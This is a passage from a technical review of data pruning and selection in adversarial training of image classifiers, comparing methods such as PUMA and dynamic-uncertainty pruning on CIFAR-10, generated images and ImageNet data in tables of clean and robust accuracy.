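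Maroto and Frossard trained the student on examples attacked with FGSM. Once the student has learned the correct sign for the first weight, the attack pushes x₁ by ε towards the teacher's boundary. Suppose ε is 0.01 and x₁ is 0.006, so the label is +1. The attack changes x₁ to −0.004. The teacher would now label the example −1, but the student is still trained on the label +1, so the example is now mislabelled.

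This can happen only to examples with a margin below ε, which are about 0.8% of the data when ε is 0.01. Removing the easiest 90% of the data keeps all of these examples, so their share rises to 8%. In the simulations with this ε, removing easy examples did worse than removing nothing once the dataset was large. With an ε of 0.001, the attack can mislabel only a tenth as many examples, and removing easy examples still worked well.

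Removing hard examples avoids the mislabelling but discards the examples that locate the boundary most precisely. With a large dataset and an ε of 0.01, removing hard examples did no better than keeping everything. The exponential improvement returned when Maroto and Frossard removed both the examples with margins below ε and those with the largest margins.

### How PUMA sets a limit for each image

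Nobody knows the true boundary between photographs of cats and dogs, so a trainer can't measure an image's true margin. Maroto and Frossard first tried to copy the solution from the simulation by using how often an image was misclassified in place of its margin. They removed the 22% of images that a robust network almost never got wrong and the 12% that it got wrong in every epoch. The resulting network was about as good as one trained after removing 22% of the images at random.

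PUMA instead keeps the hard images and weakens the attack on them:

1. Use an adversarially trained network and DeepFool to estimate each image's margin m. If the network already misclassifies the image, m is negative.
2. Remove the images with the largest margins.
3. Train a new network adversarially on the remaining images, with a separate perturbation limit for each one.

The limit for image i is

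εᵢ = −ε if mᵢ ≤ −ε; mᵢ if −ε < mᵢ < ε; ε if mᵢ ≥ ε

A negative limit reverses the attack, so the perturbation lowers the loss. If ε is 8/255, an image with a margin of 20/255 gets the full attack of 8/255, and one with a margin of 5/255 gets 5/255. If the margin is −3/255, PUMA moves the image by 3/255 in the direction that makes its label easier to predict.

PUMA removes only very easy images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, it removed those with margins above about 26/255, more than three times the perturbation limit. Ye and colleagues, by contrast, concentrate their attacks on the low-margin images that PUMA keeps.

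### Separating the pruning from the weaker attacks

Maroto and Frossard trained ResNet-18 networks with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and a million generated images. They measured robust accuracy with the C&W attack, a gradient-based attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017:

| Images removed | Attack limits | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 87.87% | 58.57% |
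| 22%, random | Standard | 87.64% | 58.27% |
| 12%, hardest by misclassification frequency | Standard | 86.05% | 58.40% |
| 22%, easiest by misclassification frequency | Standard | 88.87% | 57.40% |
| 34%, both of these groups | Standard | 87.13% | 58.39% |
| None | PUMA | 89.91% | 58.18% |
| 22%, easiest by misclassification frequency | PUMA | 90.67% | 58.15% |
| 22%, largest margins | PUMA | 90.65% | 58.42% |

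PUMA raised clean accuracy by 2.8 points and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. About two-thirds of the gain came from the new limits. They raised clean accuracy by 2.0 points on their own, and removing images added another 0.7. When the changes were made in the opposite order, removing the easiest 22% of images with standard limits added 1.0 point, and the new limits then added 1.8.

The effect of pruning seems to depend on the limits, as the model predicts. With standard limits, removing easy images lowered robust accuracy by 1.2 points. With PUMA's limits, removing the images with the largest margins raised it by 0.2 points, which is within the spread between runs. But no run combines PUMA's limits with random removal. Since random removal made so little difference with standard limits, most of PUMA's advantage might remain if the trainer removed a random 22% of the images.

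The gain from the limits came almost entirely from the hardest images. After removing the easiest 22% of images, Maroto and Frossard applied the new limits only to images that the network had misclassified in every epoch. This gave 90.66% clean and 58.15% robust accuracy, the same as applying the limits to every image. Even a crude reduction to a fixed limit of 1/255 on those hard images helped, giving 89.70% and 57.87%.

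Removing the hard images altogether was worse. During the first 100 to 150 epochs, it gave better robust accuracy than random removal, which agrees with what Dong and colleagues found on the original CIFAR-10. By the end of training, it gave worse robust accuracy than random removal, and the gap widened as more hard images were removed. Clean accuracy was lower throughout. This suggests that hard images are harmful when there are few others to learn from, and become useful as the network sees more data.

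### Does PUMA avoid mislabelled images?

Maroto and Frossard explain the improvement in the same way as in the simulation: weaker attacks stop hard images from crossing the true class boundary. If so, a more accurate network should estimate the margins better and make PUMA work better. Their own results show the opposite:

| Network used to estimate margins | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
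| ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 only | 90.65% | 58.42% |
| ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 and the same million images | 91.37% | 58.53% |
| WideResNet-28, trained on CIFAR-10 and a million images | 90.65% | 57.37% |
| WideResNet-70, trained on CIFAR-10 and 50 million other images | 88.83% | 54.80% |

The largest network, trained on the most data, gave the worst result. The best margins came from a network with the same design and training data as the final one. I therefore doubt that the true boundary is what matters. PUMA may work because it limits each attack to what the final network can learn to resist. An attack of 8/255 also rarely changes what a person sees in a photograph, so few attacked images are likely to be literally mislabelled.

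The best result takes more computation too. It requires a full adversarial training run on all the images to produce the margin network, then a DeepFool search on every image, and then another training run. Using a margin network trained on CIFAR-10 alone avoids the first run on the generated images, and the result is only slightly worse. Maroto and Frossard also tried estimating margins during training. This gave 90.87% clean and 57.49% robust accuracy without pruning, but training failed when they added pruning, with clean accuracy of only 15%.

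Another weakness is that the robust accuracies come only from C&W. How a method treats hard images can distort a comparison under a single attack, as Dong and colleagues found with PGD. PUMA's claim to preserve robustness depends on a difference of less than 0.2 points, so testing with AutoAttack could easily change the conclusion.

### PUMA on five million photographs

Maroto and Frossard also tested PUMA on a 100-class version of ImageNet-21K with about 5.3 million real photographs, each with 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. The network trained on each photograph once. DeepFool takes longer as the number of classes grows, so they used a faster method to estimate margins. They took small attack steps until the network's prediction changed, then searched between the original and attacked images for the point where the change occurred.

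| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, all images | 38.28% | 14.56% |
| PUMA limits, all images | 43.69% | 13.05% |
| PUMA limits, 10% removed | 44.66% | 7.22% |

Removing the 10% of photographs with the largest margins nearly halved robust accuracy. Maroto and Frossard attribute this to small margins and suggest that a larger network or longer training might help. Their figures suggest a more specific cause, the loss of photographs that received a full-strength attack. More than 80% of the photographs had margins below 8/255, so fewer than 20% received such an attack, and the pruning removed at least half of those.

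Many of the other photographs probably received reversed attacks. The network that estimated the margins had only 38% clean accuracy on test images. It had seen each training image just once, so it probably misclassified about 60% of those as well, and PUMA makes misclassified images easier to classify. The final network had few strong attacks to learn from. PUMA therefore seems to need a margin network that already classifies most of the training set correctly. This test had no random baseline, but randomly removing 10% of the images would have kept the share of full-strength attacks the same.

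### Scores based on fluctuating confidence

Nieth and colleagues took a different approach. Their fluctuation score, called dynamic uncertainty, comes from earlier work on ordinary training. If pⱼ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class at epoch j, the score is

U = average over k of SD(pₖ₋₉, …, pₖ)

where SD is the standard deviation over a ten-epoch window. In adversarial training, they calculate p on the attacked image. The method keeps the images with the highest scores. An image that the network always gets right has a steady confidence and a low score, but so does one that it always gets wrong. Dynamic uncertainty can therefore remove images from both ends of the difficulty ranking.

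Slow changes in the network's confidence have little effect on the standard deviation within a ten-epoch window. If its confidence in an image rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.9 over 300 epochs, the standard deviation within each window is only about 0.007. If the confidence alternates between 0.5 and 0.7, the standard deviation is about 0.105, or 15 times as large.

Nieth and colleagues designed a second score, frequency pruning, to include slow changes as well. It uses a Fourier transform to break the confidence curve into waves of different frequencies, then measures their size at every frequency. A slow rise in confidence produces large low-frequency waves, so the first image in the example would score much higher than it does under dynamic uncertainty. They tested frequency pruning only under the ℓ2 limit, to save computation.

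On the original CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack, the robust accuracies were:

| Limit and share removed | All images | Dynamic uncertainty | Frequency pruning | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 25% | 54.19% | 52.58% | not run | 47.58% |
| ℓ∞, 50% | 54.19% | 41.04% | not run | 44.93% |
| ℓ2, 25% | 72.97% | 72.81% | 72.91% | 67.20% |
| ℓ2, 50% | 72.97% | 66.93% | 66.22% | 64.21% |

Under the ℓ2 limit, removing a quarter of the images by either score caused almost no loss, and both scores beat random removal at both sizes. Under the ℓ∞ limit, dynamic uncertainty fell behind random removal at 50%, but its clean accuracy was still higher (80.2% compared with 77.4%). Scoring attacked images mattered here. When Nieth and colleagues scored the clean images with the same adversarially trained network, robust accuracy after removing half was only 33.9%.

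Nieth and colleagues report no spread between runs, and their random baseline gives an unexpected result. Under the ℓ∞ limit, removing the first quarter of the images at random lowered robust accuracy by 6.6 points, and removing the second quarter lowered it by only 2.7. If the dataset contained many redundant images, removing the first quarter should have lowered accuracy less than removing the second. The ℓ2 results show the same pattern, which they don't explain.

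### Estimating scores for new images

To avoid training on millions of generated images just to score them, Nieth and colleagues score a small set and estimate the rest:

1. Train adversarially on 100,000 generated images and, in a separate run, on the original CIFAR-10, and score every image in both sets.
2. Use a pre-trained network to turn each image into a short list of numbers, its embedding, so that similar images have similar embeddings.
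3. For each new image, find the k scored images with the closest embeddings.
4. Use the average of their scores as the new image's score.

For example, if k is 4 and the nearest images have scores of 0.05, 0.06, 0.09 and 0.12, the new image gets a score of 0.08. Nieth and colleagues chose k and the embedding by searching for the combination with the smallest error. For dynamic uncertainty under the ℓ2 limit, k was 35. Using scored images from both sources gave better estimates than using either source alone.

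Finding neighbours needs no attacks and no training on the new images, so it takes much less computation than calculating the true scores. The estimates are less accurate, though, because an image with an unusually high score often has neighbours with ordinary ones, and averaging pulls its estimate towards the mean. If the neighbours' scores were unrelated to the image's own, averaging 35 of them would make the estimates about a sixth as spread out as the true scores.

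The real differences between images' scores shrink while random errors remain, so errors determine more of the ranking. If every score shrank by the same proportion, the ranking would stay the same and pruning would be unaffected. The errors matter most where many images have similar scores. Removing 50% of the images puts the cut-off in the middle of the ranking, where small errors can move many images across it.

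Nieth and colleagues checked the estimates on another 50,000 generated images, for which they also calculated the true scores. Training on all of these images gave 53.32% robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ limit. These are the results after pruning:

| Share removed | True scores | Estimated scores | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.26% | 50.39% | 47.95% |
| 50% | 48.52% | 42.11% | 45.37% |

With 25% of the images removed, the estimated scores kept a little more than half of the true scores' advantage over random selection. With 50% removed, the estimated scores did more than 3 points worse than random selection, while the true scores did about 3 points better. The score therefore worked on these images, and the poor results came from estimating it.

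Removing 50% of the images by estimated score reduced clean accuracy to 67.1%, compared with 78.2% for random removal. This large drop suggests that the pruning may have removed too much of some classes. An image's nearest neighbours usually belong to its own class, so averaging their scores could give nearly the same value to every image in a class and make the ranking depend heavily on class. Nieth and colleagues didn't run a class-balanced version, which would have tested this explanation.

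### One million images out of two million

For the large experiment, Nieth and colleagues took two million generated images, removed half by estimated score or at random, and trained a WideResNet-28-10 on the rest together with CIFAR-10. In the balanced versions, they ranked images only against others in the same class. They also list the published results of Wang and colleagues for a million images:

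| How the million images were chosen | Clean accuracy, ℓ∞ | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring 20% of five million (Wang and colleagues) | 91.12% | 63.35% | 79.98% |
| Random | 90.86% | 63.13% | 80.79% |
| Dynamic uncertainty | 91.22% | 62.29% | 80.89% |
| Dynamic uncertainty, balanced | 90.50% | 63.56% | 81.28% |
| Frequency pruning | not run | not run | 81.00% |
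| Frequency pruning, balanced | not run | not run | 81.38% |

Balanced pruning beat random selection in robust accuracy by 0.4 points under the ℓ∞ limit and by up to 0.6 under the ℓ2 limit. Wang and colleagues trained one of their networks five times and found that its robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.12 points. If the runs here varied as much, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.17. The 0.4-point gain would then probably be real, but it is small, and clean accuracy fell by about the same amount. Without balancing, pruning by dynamic uncertainty gave robust accuracy 0.8 points lower than random selection did under the ℓ∞ limit.

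The experiment has no result for training on all two million images, so we can't tell how much pruning reduced robustness. With the number of updates fixed, that run would have taken no longer than the others, so someone who already has two million images would want to know whether using all of them is better than using the best million.

Judging by the table, the filter in the original recipe doesn't seem to have helped much either, even though keeping only the top-scoring fifth of the images required generating five times as many. Training on random images gave 0.2 points less robustness than training on filtered ones under the ℓ∞ limit, but 0.8 points more under the ℓ2 limit. The two sets of results come from different research groups, so small differences in training may have affected them.

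### Choosing and steering generated images

A trainer can also change which images the diffusion model produces. Unlike pruning, this could save generation time. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process* (Ouyang, Xie and Cheng, 2022) reports that an earlier project took more than 99 GPU-days to generate 100 million images.

Maroto and Frossard suggest steering diffusion models towards low-margin images. Ouyang and colleagues steer them the other way, towards images whose classes are easier to tell apart. Their argument uses the same simple model as Carmon and colleagues, with one class centred at μ and the other at −μ. The generated data has its centres at cμ and −cμ, so a larger c separates the classes more. With n real examples in d dimensions and a perturbation limit of ε, they prove that a very low error under attack is achievable if the number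 of generated examples is at least

(288n / c) · ε² · √(d/n)

Doubling c halves this number. In a simulation with 100 dimensions and ten generated examples, raising c from 1 to 1.5 increased robust accuracy from 65.6% to 76.0%. With 100 examples, the same change increased it only from 82.4% to 83.4%. Easy examples therefore helped most when there were few of them, which fits the pattern in Maroto and Frossard's model.

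Ouyang and colleagues steer image generation by adding the gradient of a contrastive loss at each step, which pushes the images in a batch apart. On CIFAR-10, they compared this with ordinary generation for two types of diffusion model and three dataset sizes, from 50,000 to a million generated images. Steering changed robust accuracy under AutoAttack by −0.1 to +0.7 points. The standard deviations were up to about 0.3 points, so several of these differences may be due to chance.

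They also compared two rules for selecting images after generation. One kept the images with the largest loss gradients on clean inputs, and the other kept those with the largest gradients under attack. With 50,000 generated images, the rule based on attacks gave a robust accuracy of 55.2%, compared with 49.5% for the rule based on clean inputs. With a million, the difference nearly disappeared (57.2% compared with 57.1%). The comparison didn't include random selection, so it doesn't show whether either rule was better than choosing images at random.

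*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) found a larger effect in a set of six million generated images. The researchers trained a network to distinguish generated images from real ones, even under small attacks, and used it to score how artificial each image looked. They sorted the images into ten equal groups by score and trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with CIFAR-10. The most realistic group gave up to 4 points more robust accuracy than the most artificial. The advantage over a random tenth is probably smaller, because this result compares the best tenth with the worst.

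### Work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers don't seem to have published a new method for pruning generated images in adversarial training since 2024. Recent work has instead tried to learn more from each image. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) adds a loss term that makes the classifier's internal features for an attacked image resemble the diffusion model's features for the same image with a little noise.

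With a million generated images and 400 epochs, adding the new term raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 63.35% to 64.09%, and clean accuracy from 91.1% to 92.3%. Training for 800 epochs without the term gave a robust accuracy of 63.96%. The 0.74-point gain in robust accuracy is larger than the 0.4 points that Nieth and colleagues got from balanced pruning under the same limit, and clean accuracy rose instead of falling. But the method needs extra computation to obtain the diffusion model's features.

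Huang and colleagues also suggest that image quality may not be the main reason generated images help, although earlier papers mostly credited it. They point out that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. Until researchers know which property matters, it is hard to design a score that selects for it.

Selection can matter much more in other kinds of adversarial training. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) trains language models on generated harmful prompts. For each harmful behaviour, the researchers generated 1,000 prompts and kept either the 16 most likely to produce the harmful response or the 16 least likely. Training on the first set gave 78% robustness, compared with 39% for the second. Even one prompt per behaviour from the first set was more useful than all 16 from the second.

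In ordinary training, *Let Training Guide Selection* (2026) filters generated data while the network trains. It keeps examples whose gradients point in a similar direction to a running average of gradients on real data. For images from three generators, this raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points while using 20–30% fewer generated examples. The method could suit adversarial training because it can remove examples without first completing a full training run. But, as with GRAFT, it would save little computation if it had to attack each image before deciding whether to keep it.

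## How much data can be removed without losing robustness?

On the original CIFAR-10, the best selection rules removed 25–40% of the images and lost less than 2 points of robust accuracy, while removing 20–25% at random lowered it by 5 to 7 points. With a million generated images and a fixed amount of training, dropping half of the generated images lowers robust accuracy by less than a point. The experiments don't support any particular percentage for photo datasets as large as ImageNet.

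### Why robust learning needs more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studied the simple model that Carmon and colleagues later used for unlabelled data. Each example is a list of d numbers, generated by multiplying the vector μ by the label y (+1 or −1) and adding random noise.

Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of μ is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. Consider a linear classifier whose weights are a single training example multiplied by its label. On a new example, the weighted sum multiplied by the true label averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600. It is almost always positive, so the classifier is almost always right.

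Suppose an attacker can shift each number by up to 0.25. The shifts, each chosen to lower the sum, together lower it by about 10,200, which fools the classifier on about half of the examples. If the trainer averages 25 labelled examples instead of using one, the noise in the weights falls to a fifth, and the same attack lowers the sum by only about 2,900.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that, in a setting where one example is enough for ordinary classification, robust classification needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d. They also prove that with fewer than roughly ε²√d / log d examples, any learning algorithm has an expected error under attack close to 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

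Natural images may not behave the same way, as a second model in the same paper shows. In this model, each number is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class slightly more often than not. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each number to +1 or −1 erases any perturbation smaller than 1, so it needs only one example. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robustness, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. This may be another reason Kaufmann and colleagues could remove so much of MNIST.

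The lower bound also assumes that the examples are independent random draws. A pruned set violates this assumption because whether an example is kept depends on the rest of the data. The theorem therefore sets no minimum size for a well-chosen subset.

Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random, class-balanced subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The networks needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than without one. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did as the subsets grew.

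### More generated images with the same amount of training

Wang and colleagues, whose training recipe both large-scale pruning studies use, varied the number of generated images added to CIFAR-10. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 for 400 epochs each time, with the same number of updates. These are the robust accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Generated images | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
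| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 10 million | 64.19% | 64.28% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The first 500,000 generated images added 8.4 points of robustness at the best epoch, and the next 49.5 million added only 1.8. Robust overfitting had almost disappeared by 500,000 images. With smaller sets, the robustness lost by removing data depends heavily on when training stops. Cutting the set from 200,000 images to 100,000 lowered robustness by 1.1 points with early stopping and 5.7 without it.

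The curve flattens at the end partly because the training run is short. Each epoch uses 35,000 generated images, so 400 epochs draw 14 million, and no run could use all 50 million. If the draws are random, a pool of 5 million supplies about 4.7 million different images and a pool of 50 million about 12 million. With ten times as large a pool, the network trains on only 2.6 times as many different images. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the network was too small to use all the data.

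Longer training makes a large pool of generated images more useful. With 20 million generated images and larger batches, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3%. Without generated images, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 slightly lowered robust accuracy, even when measured at the best epoch.

The recipe's filter makes the million-image result harder to compare with the results for larger sets. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) draws its million images at random from the unfiltered five million, so its results for different sizes are comparable. Its experiments concern certified robustness, which comes with a mathematical guarantee, so its accuracies shouldn't be plotted on this curve.

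### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted such laws to adversarial training on generated CIFAR-10 images. They used eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters and datasets of 5 to 100 million images. Their formula also depends on image quality. For their best image generator, the fitted values give approximately

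L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 7.5/D^0.23 + 0.56

where L is the TRADES loss under attack, N the number of parameters and D the number of images. The last term is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and dataset. A second fit converts loss to robust accuracy under PGD, with each 0.01 of loss costing about 0.75 points.

Halving D multiplies the middle term by 2^0.23, or about 1.17. Cutting the dataset from 10 million images to 5 million therefore raises the loss by 0.032 and lowers robust accuracy by about 2.4 points. Cutting it from 100 million to 50 million lowers robust accuracy by about 1.4 points.

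These estimates are much larger than the 0.1 points that Wang and colleagues lost by going from 10 million to 5 million images. The main reason is probably that the networks behind the scaling law were trained on each image only once, so halving the data also halved the number of updates. At this size, training with fewer updates seems to hurt robustness more than having less varied images does.

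The law can't predict the effect of pruning the original CIFAR-10. For 50,000 images and a network of 53 million parameters, it gives a robust accuracy of about 30%, far below the 54% that networks reach by training on those images repeatedly. The better estimates for small sets come from actual comparisons:

| Images before → after | Robust accuracy lost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 → 25,000 original | 9.3 points | Nieth and colleagues, random removal |
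| 50,000 → 25,000 generated | 8.0 points | Nieth and colleagues, random removal |
| 100,000 → 50,000 generated | 3.0 points | Nieth and colleagues, two separate sets |
| 1 million → 500,000 generated, plus CIFAR-10 | 0.6 points | Wang and colleagues, equal updates |
| 10 million → 5 million generated, plus CIFAR-10 | 0.1 points | Wang and colleagues, equal updates |
| 10 million → 5 million generated, each seen once | about 2.4 points | Scaling law |
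| 100 million → 50 million generated, each seen once | about 1.4 points | Scaling law |

The scaling law also implies that removing data at random saves no computation when network size and dataset size are already optimally balanced for the compute budget. If half of the images were removed, the network would have to be about 2.3 times as large to keep the same loss, and total computation would rise by about 15%.

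Bartoldson and colleagues found that the previous record holder, a 267-million-parameter network from Wang and colleagues, was too large for its training set. With the same computation, they trained a 79-million-parameter network on more data and raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.7% to 71.6%. When millions of generated images are available, shrinking the network may be a better way to save computation than shrinking the dataset.

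*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attack success falls by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in model size. Because this figure measures the effect of model size, we can't use it to estimate how much robustness is lost when data is removed. It also averages over random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, and doesn't include PGD or AutoAttack.

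### Results from the pruning and coreset studies

This table gives the loss of robust accuracy compared with training on all the data. "Reselected" means that the subset changed during training.

| Study and rule | Dataset | Share removed | Removal | Attack | Points lost | Points lost at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufmann and colleagues, both ends by loss | CIFAR-10 | 20% | Permanent | AutoAttack | 6.8 | 5.0 |
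| Kaufmann and colleagues, both ends by loss | CIFAR-10 | 60% | Permanent | AutoAttack | 19.3 | 11.1 |
| Dong and colleagues, hardest | CIFAR-10 | 40% | Permanent | AutoAttack | under 1 | more, no figure |
| Nieth and colleagues, dynamic uncertainty, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 | 25% | Permanent | AutoAttack | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Nieth and colleagues, dynamic uncertainty, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 | 50% | Permanent | AutoAttack | 13.2 | 9.3 |
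| Nieth and colleagues, dynamic uncertainty, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | 25% | Permanent | AutoAttack | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Nieth and colleagues, dynamic uncertainty, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | 50% | Permanent | AutoAttack | 6.0 | 8.8 |
| Ramesh and colleagues, EasyCore | CIFAR-10 | 40% | Permanent | PGD | unknown | 1.7 more than EasyCore |
| Guo and colleagues, DRE, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 50% | Never labelled | AutoAttack | 4.0 | 5.3 |
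| Li and colleagues, Adv-GRAD-MATCH | CIFAR-10 | 70% | Reselected | AutoAttack | 6.9 | not reported |
| Li and colleagues, Adv-GRAD-MATCH | CIFAR-100 | 50% | Reselected | AutoAttack | 3.0 | not reported |
| Dolatabadi and colleagues, GRAD-MATCH | ImageNet-100 | 50% | Reselected | PGD | 1.8 | not reported |
| Xu and colleagues, without labels | CIFAR-10 | 80% | Reselected | AutoAttack | 2.0 | 9.3 |
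| Xu and colleagues, with labels | ImageNet-1K at 32 × 32 | 80% | Reselected | PGD | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Maroto and Frossard, PUMA | CIFAR-10 and 1 million generated | 22% | Permanent | C&W | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Maroto and Frossard, PUMA | 5.3 million photographs | 10% | Permanent | C&W | 7.3 | not reported |
| Nieth and colleagues, balanced, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 and 2 million generated | 50% | Permanent | AutoAttack | unknown | 0.4 more than balanced pruning |

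### Which rows can be compared?

The safest comparisons are between a selection rule and random removal in the same row. In the first PUMA row, however, even this comparison mixes the effect of pruning with that of weaker attacks.

Whether removing data appears to reduce robustness can depend on the attack used for testing. When Li and colleagues trained with MART on CIFAR-100, the model trained on their Adv-GRAD-MATCH coreset was 1.0 point more robust than the one trained on the full data under PGD, but 1.4 points less robust under AutoAttack. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, Adv-GLISTER lost 5.8 points under PGD and 7.5 under AutoAttack. Because the difference between the two attacks varies, subtracting a fixed number of points from PGD results doesn't make them comparable with AutoAttack results.

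The rows also differ in how much training the networks received. Kaufmann and colleagues fixed the number of epochs in a short run, so networks trained on less data received fewer updates, which may account for part of the lost robustness. Fewer updates probably matter less in long runs on the original CIFAR-10, since the network that Wang and colleagues trained without generated images was most robust at epoch 91 of 400. The experiments with a million generated images avoid the problem by fixing the number of updates.

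The rows with reselection aren't comparable with those for permanent removal. The two rows from Xu and colleagues also come from different tests, one after training a linear classifier on clean images and the other after adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network.

Absolute losses can also be misleading. In Li and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy fell by 6.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and only 3.0 on CIFAR-100, but the relative losses were similar, at 14% and 13% of the robust accuracy with full data.

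Nieth and colleagues never trained on all two million generated images, but results from Wang and colleagues give a rough idea of what the second million would have added. Going from one million to five million images added 0.7 points in their experiments, so the second million alone would probably have added less. Balanced pruning gained 0.4 points over random removal, so it may have recovered much of that gain. This estimate assumes that the filter on the first million had little effect.

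The studies also differ in how many runs they average, which matters when results are close, and in whether their speed-ups include the time spent selecting data.

A fair test of a selection rule would therefore include:

- Training on all the data, both for the full schedule and for a shorter one that takes as much computation as selection and pruned training together.
- A class-balanced random subset, redrawn whenever the rule changes its own subset.
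- Several runs of each setting, tested with AutoAttack.
- Clean and robust accuracy for each class.

### What averages hide

Every robust accuracy in the table is an average over the whole test set. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes with 1,000 test images each, so a 1-point fall in the average could mean that one class lost 10 points and the others lost nothing.

Pruning can easily cause such an imbalance, because a rule that ranks all the images together may remove far more from some classes than from others. Suppose it removes 25% of CIFAR-10 but takes half of the images in two classes. The other eight classes would lose only 19% each. Random removal largely avoids this, because it takes about 1,250 images from each class, usually within 30 or so of that number.

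When Nieth and colleagues pruned two million generated images under the ℓ∞ limit, their pruning score did better or worse than random removal depending on class balance. But they don't report accuracy by class, so we can't tell which classes the unbalanced pruning harmed. Keeping the same number of images in each class may not make the classes equally robust, since some may need more images than others.

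Measuring effects on single classes takes more than one run. If robust accuracy is about 50%, sampling error from the finite test set alone has a standard deviation of 1.6 points for a single CIFAR-10 class, compared with 0.5 points for the whole test set. For a CIFAR-100 class, which has only 100 test images, it is 4 to 5 points.

The test set also includes attacked images that people can't classify. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people and GPT-4 the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. They judged 727 of these, or 7% of the full test set, to be invalid, meaning the attacked image no longer clearly showed the labelled class. The three people were members of the research team, so this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that perturbations of 8/255 change what people see more often than one might expect.

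In one example from the paper, a ten-step training attack made a horse look partly like a dog. This supports the reasoning behind PUMA, that some attacked images end up with the wrong label. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing such images during training, but they don't test this or estimate how many such images there are.

### Language models

Evidence from language models doesn't yet show what share of the training data can be removed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) examines how much computation adversarial training needs to bring an attack's success rate below 10%. Its case study trains Pythia language models of different sizes to detect spam. The computation needed grew roughly as model size to the power of 0.55–0.66, so a model ten times as large would need about four times as much. Pretraining computation grew tenfold for the same increase in size. These figures describe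 the effect of increasing model size, not of removing examples.

Models of every size failed to reach the 10% target when they trained against a weaker attack. The prompt-selection experiment in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* compared the most and least useful prompts, so it doesn't show how much of a typical training set a trainer could remove.

### Small original datasets

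With a good ranking of the images in CIFAR-10, a trainer can probably remove a quarter of them and lose less than 2 points of robust accuracy. Under the ℓ2 limit, the drop may be close to zero. Dong and colleagues removed 40%, but that result is less certain to carry over to other networks, because they used a ResNet-18 and found that removing hard images helped larger networks less.

Permanently removing half is much riskier, with losses in the table ranging from 4 to 13 points. Even removing 20% without a ranking loses about 5 points in a short training run. Accuracy doesn't seem to collapse suddenly below any particular dataset size. When Li and colleagues increased their coresets from 10% to 70% of CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD rose gradually towards the full-data result.

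### Large generated datasets

With a million generated images and 400 epochs, removing half at random should lower robustness by about 0.6 points, judging by the results of Wang and colleagues. Cutting the images by 98%, from 50 million to 1 million, reduced it by only 1.2 points. Since the number of updates stayed the same, using fewer images saves generation and storage but not training time. A trainer who plans to remove images at random can generate fewer of them instead.

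These percentages apply only to short training runs. Additional images are more useful in runs of thousands of epochs. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, which reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, was trained on 300 million different generated images.

### ImageNet-scale data

The ImageNet-1K results of Xu and colleagues are encouraging, but they come from small images and coresets that changed during training. PUMA's row is the only one for permanent removal from millions of photographs. Its weaker attacks probably caused much of the loss, so it provides little evidence about other selection rules.

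The AdvXL experiment that added ImageNet-21K to ImageNet-1K gives an indirect estimate. Adding the data raised robust accuracy under PGD by 1.4 points, so removing about 90% of the combined data lowered it by the same amount. But the remaining images matched the test set, and each appeared about 200 times during training. Removing 90% of ImageNet-1K itself would leave only about 128 images per class and could reduce robust accuracy far more.
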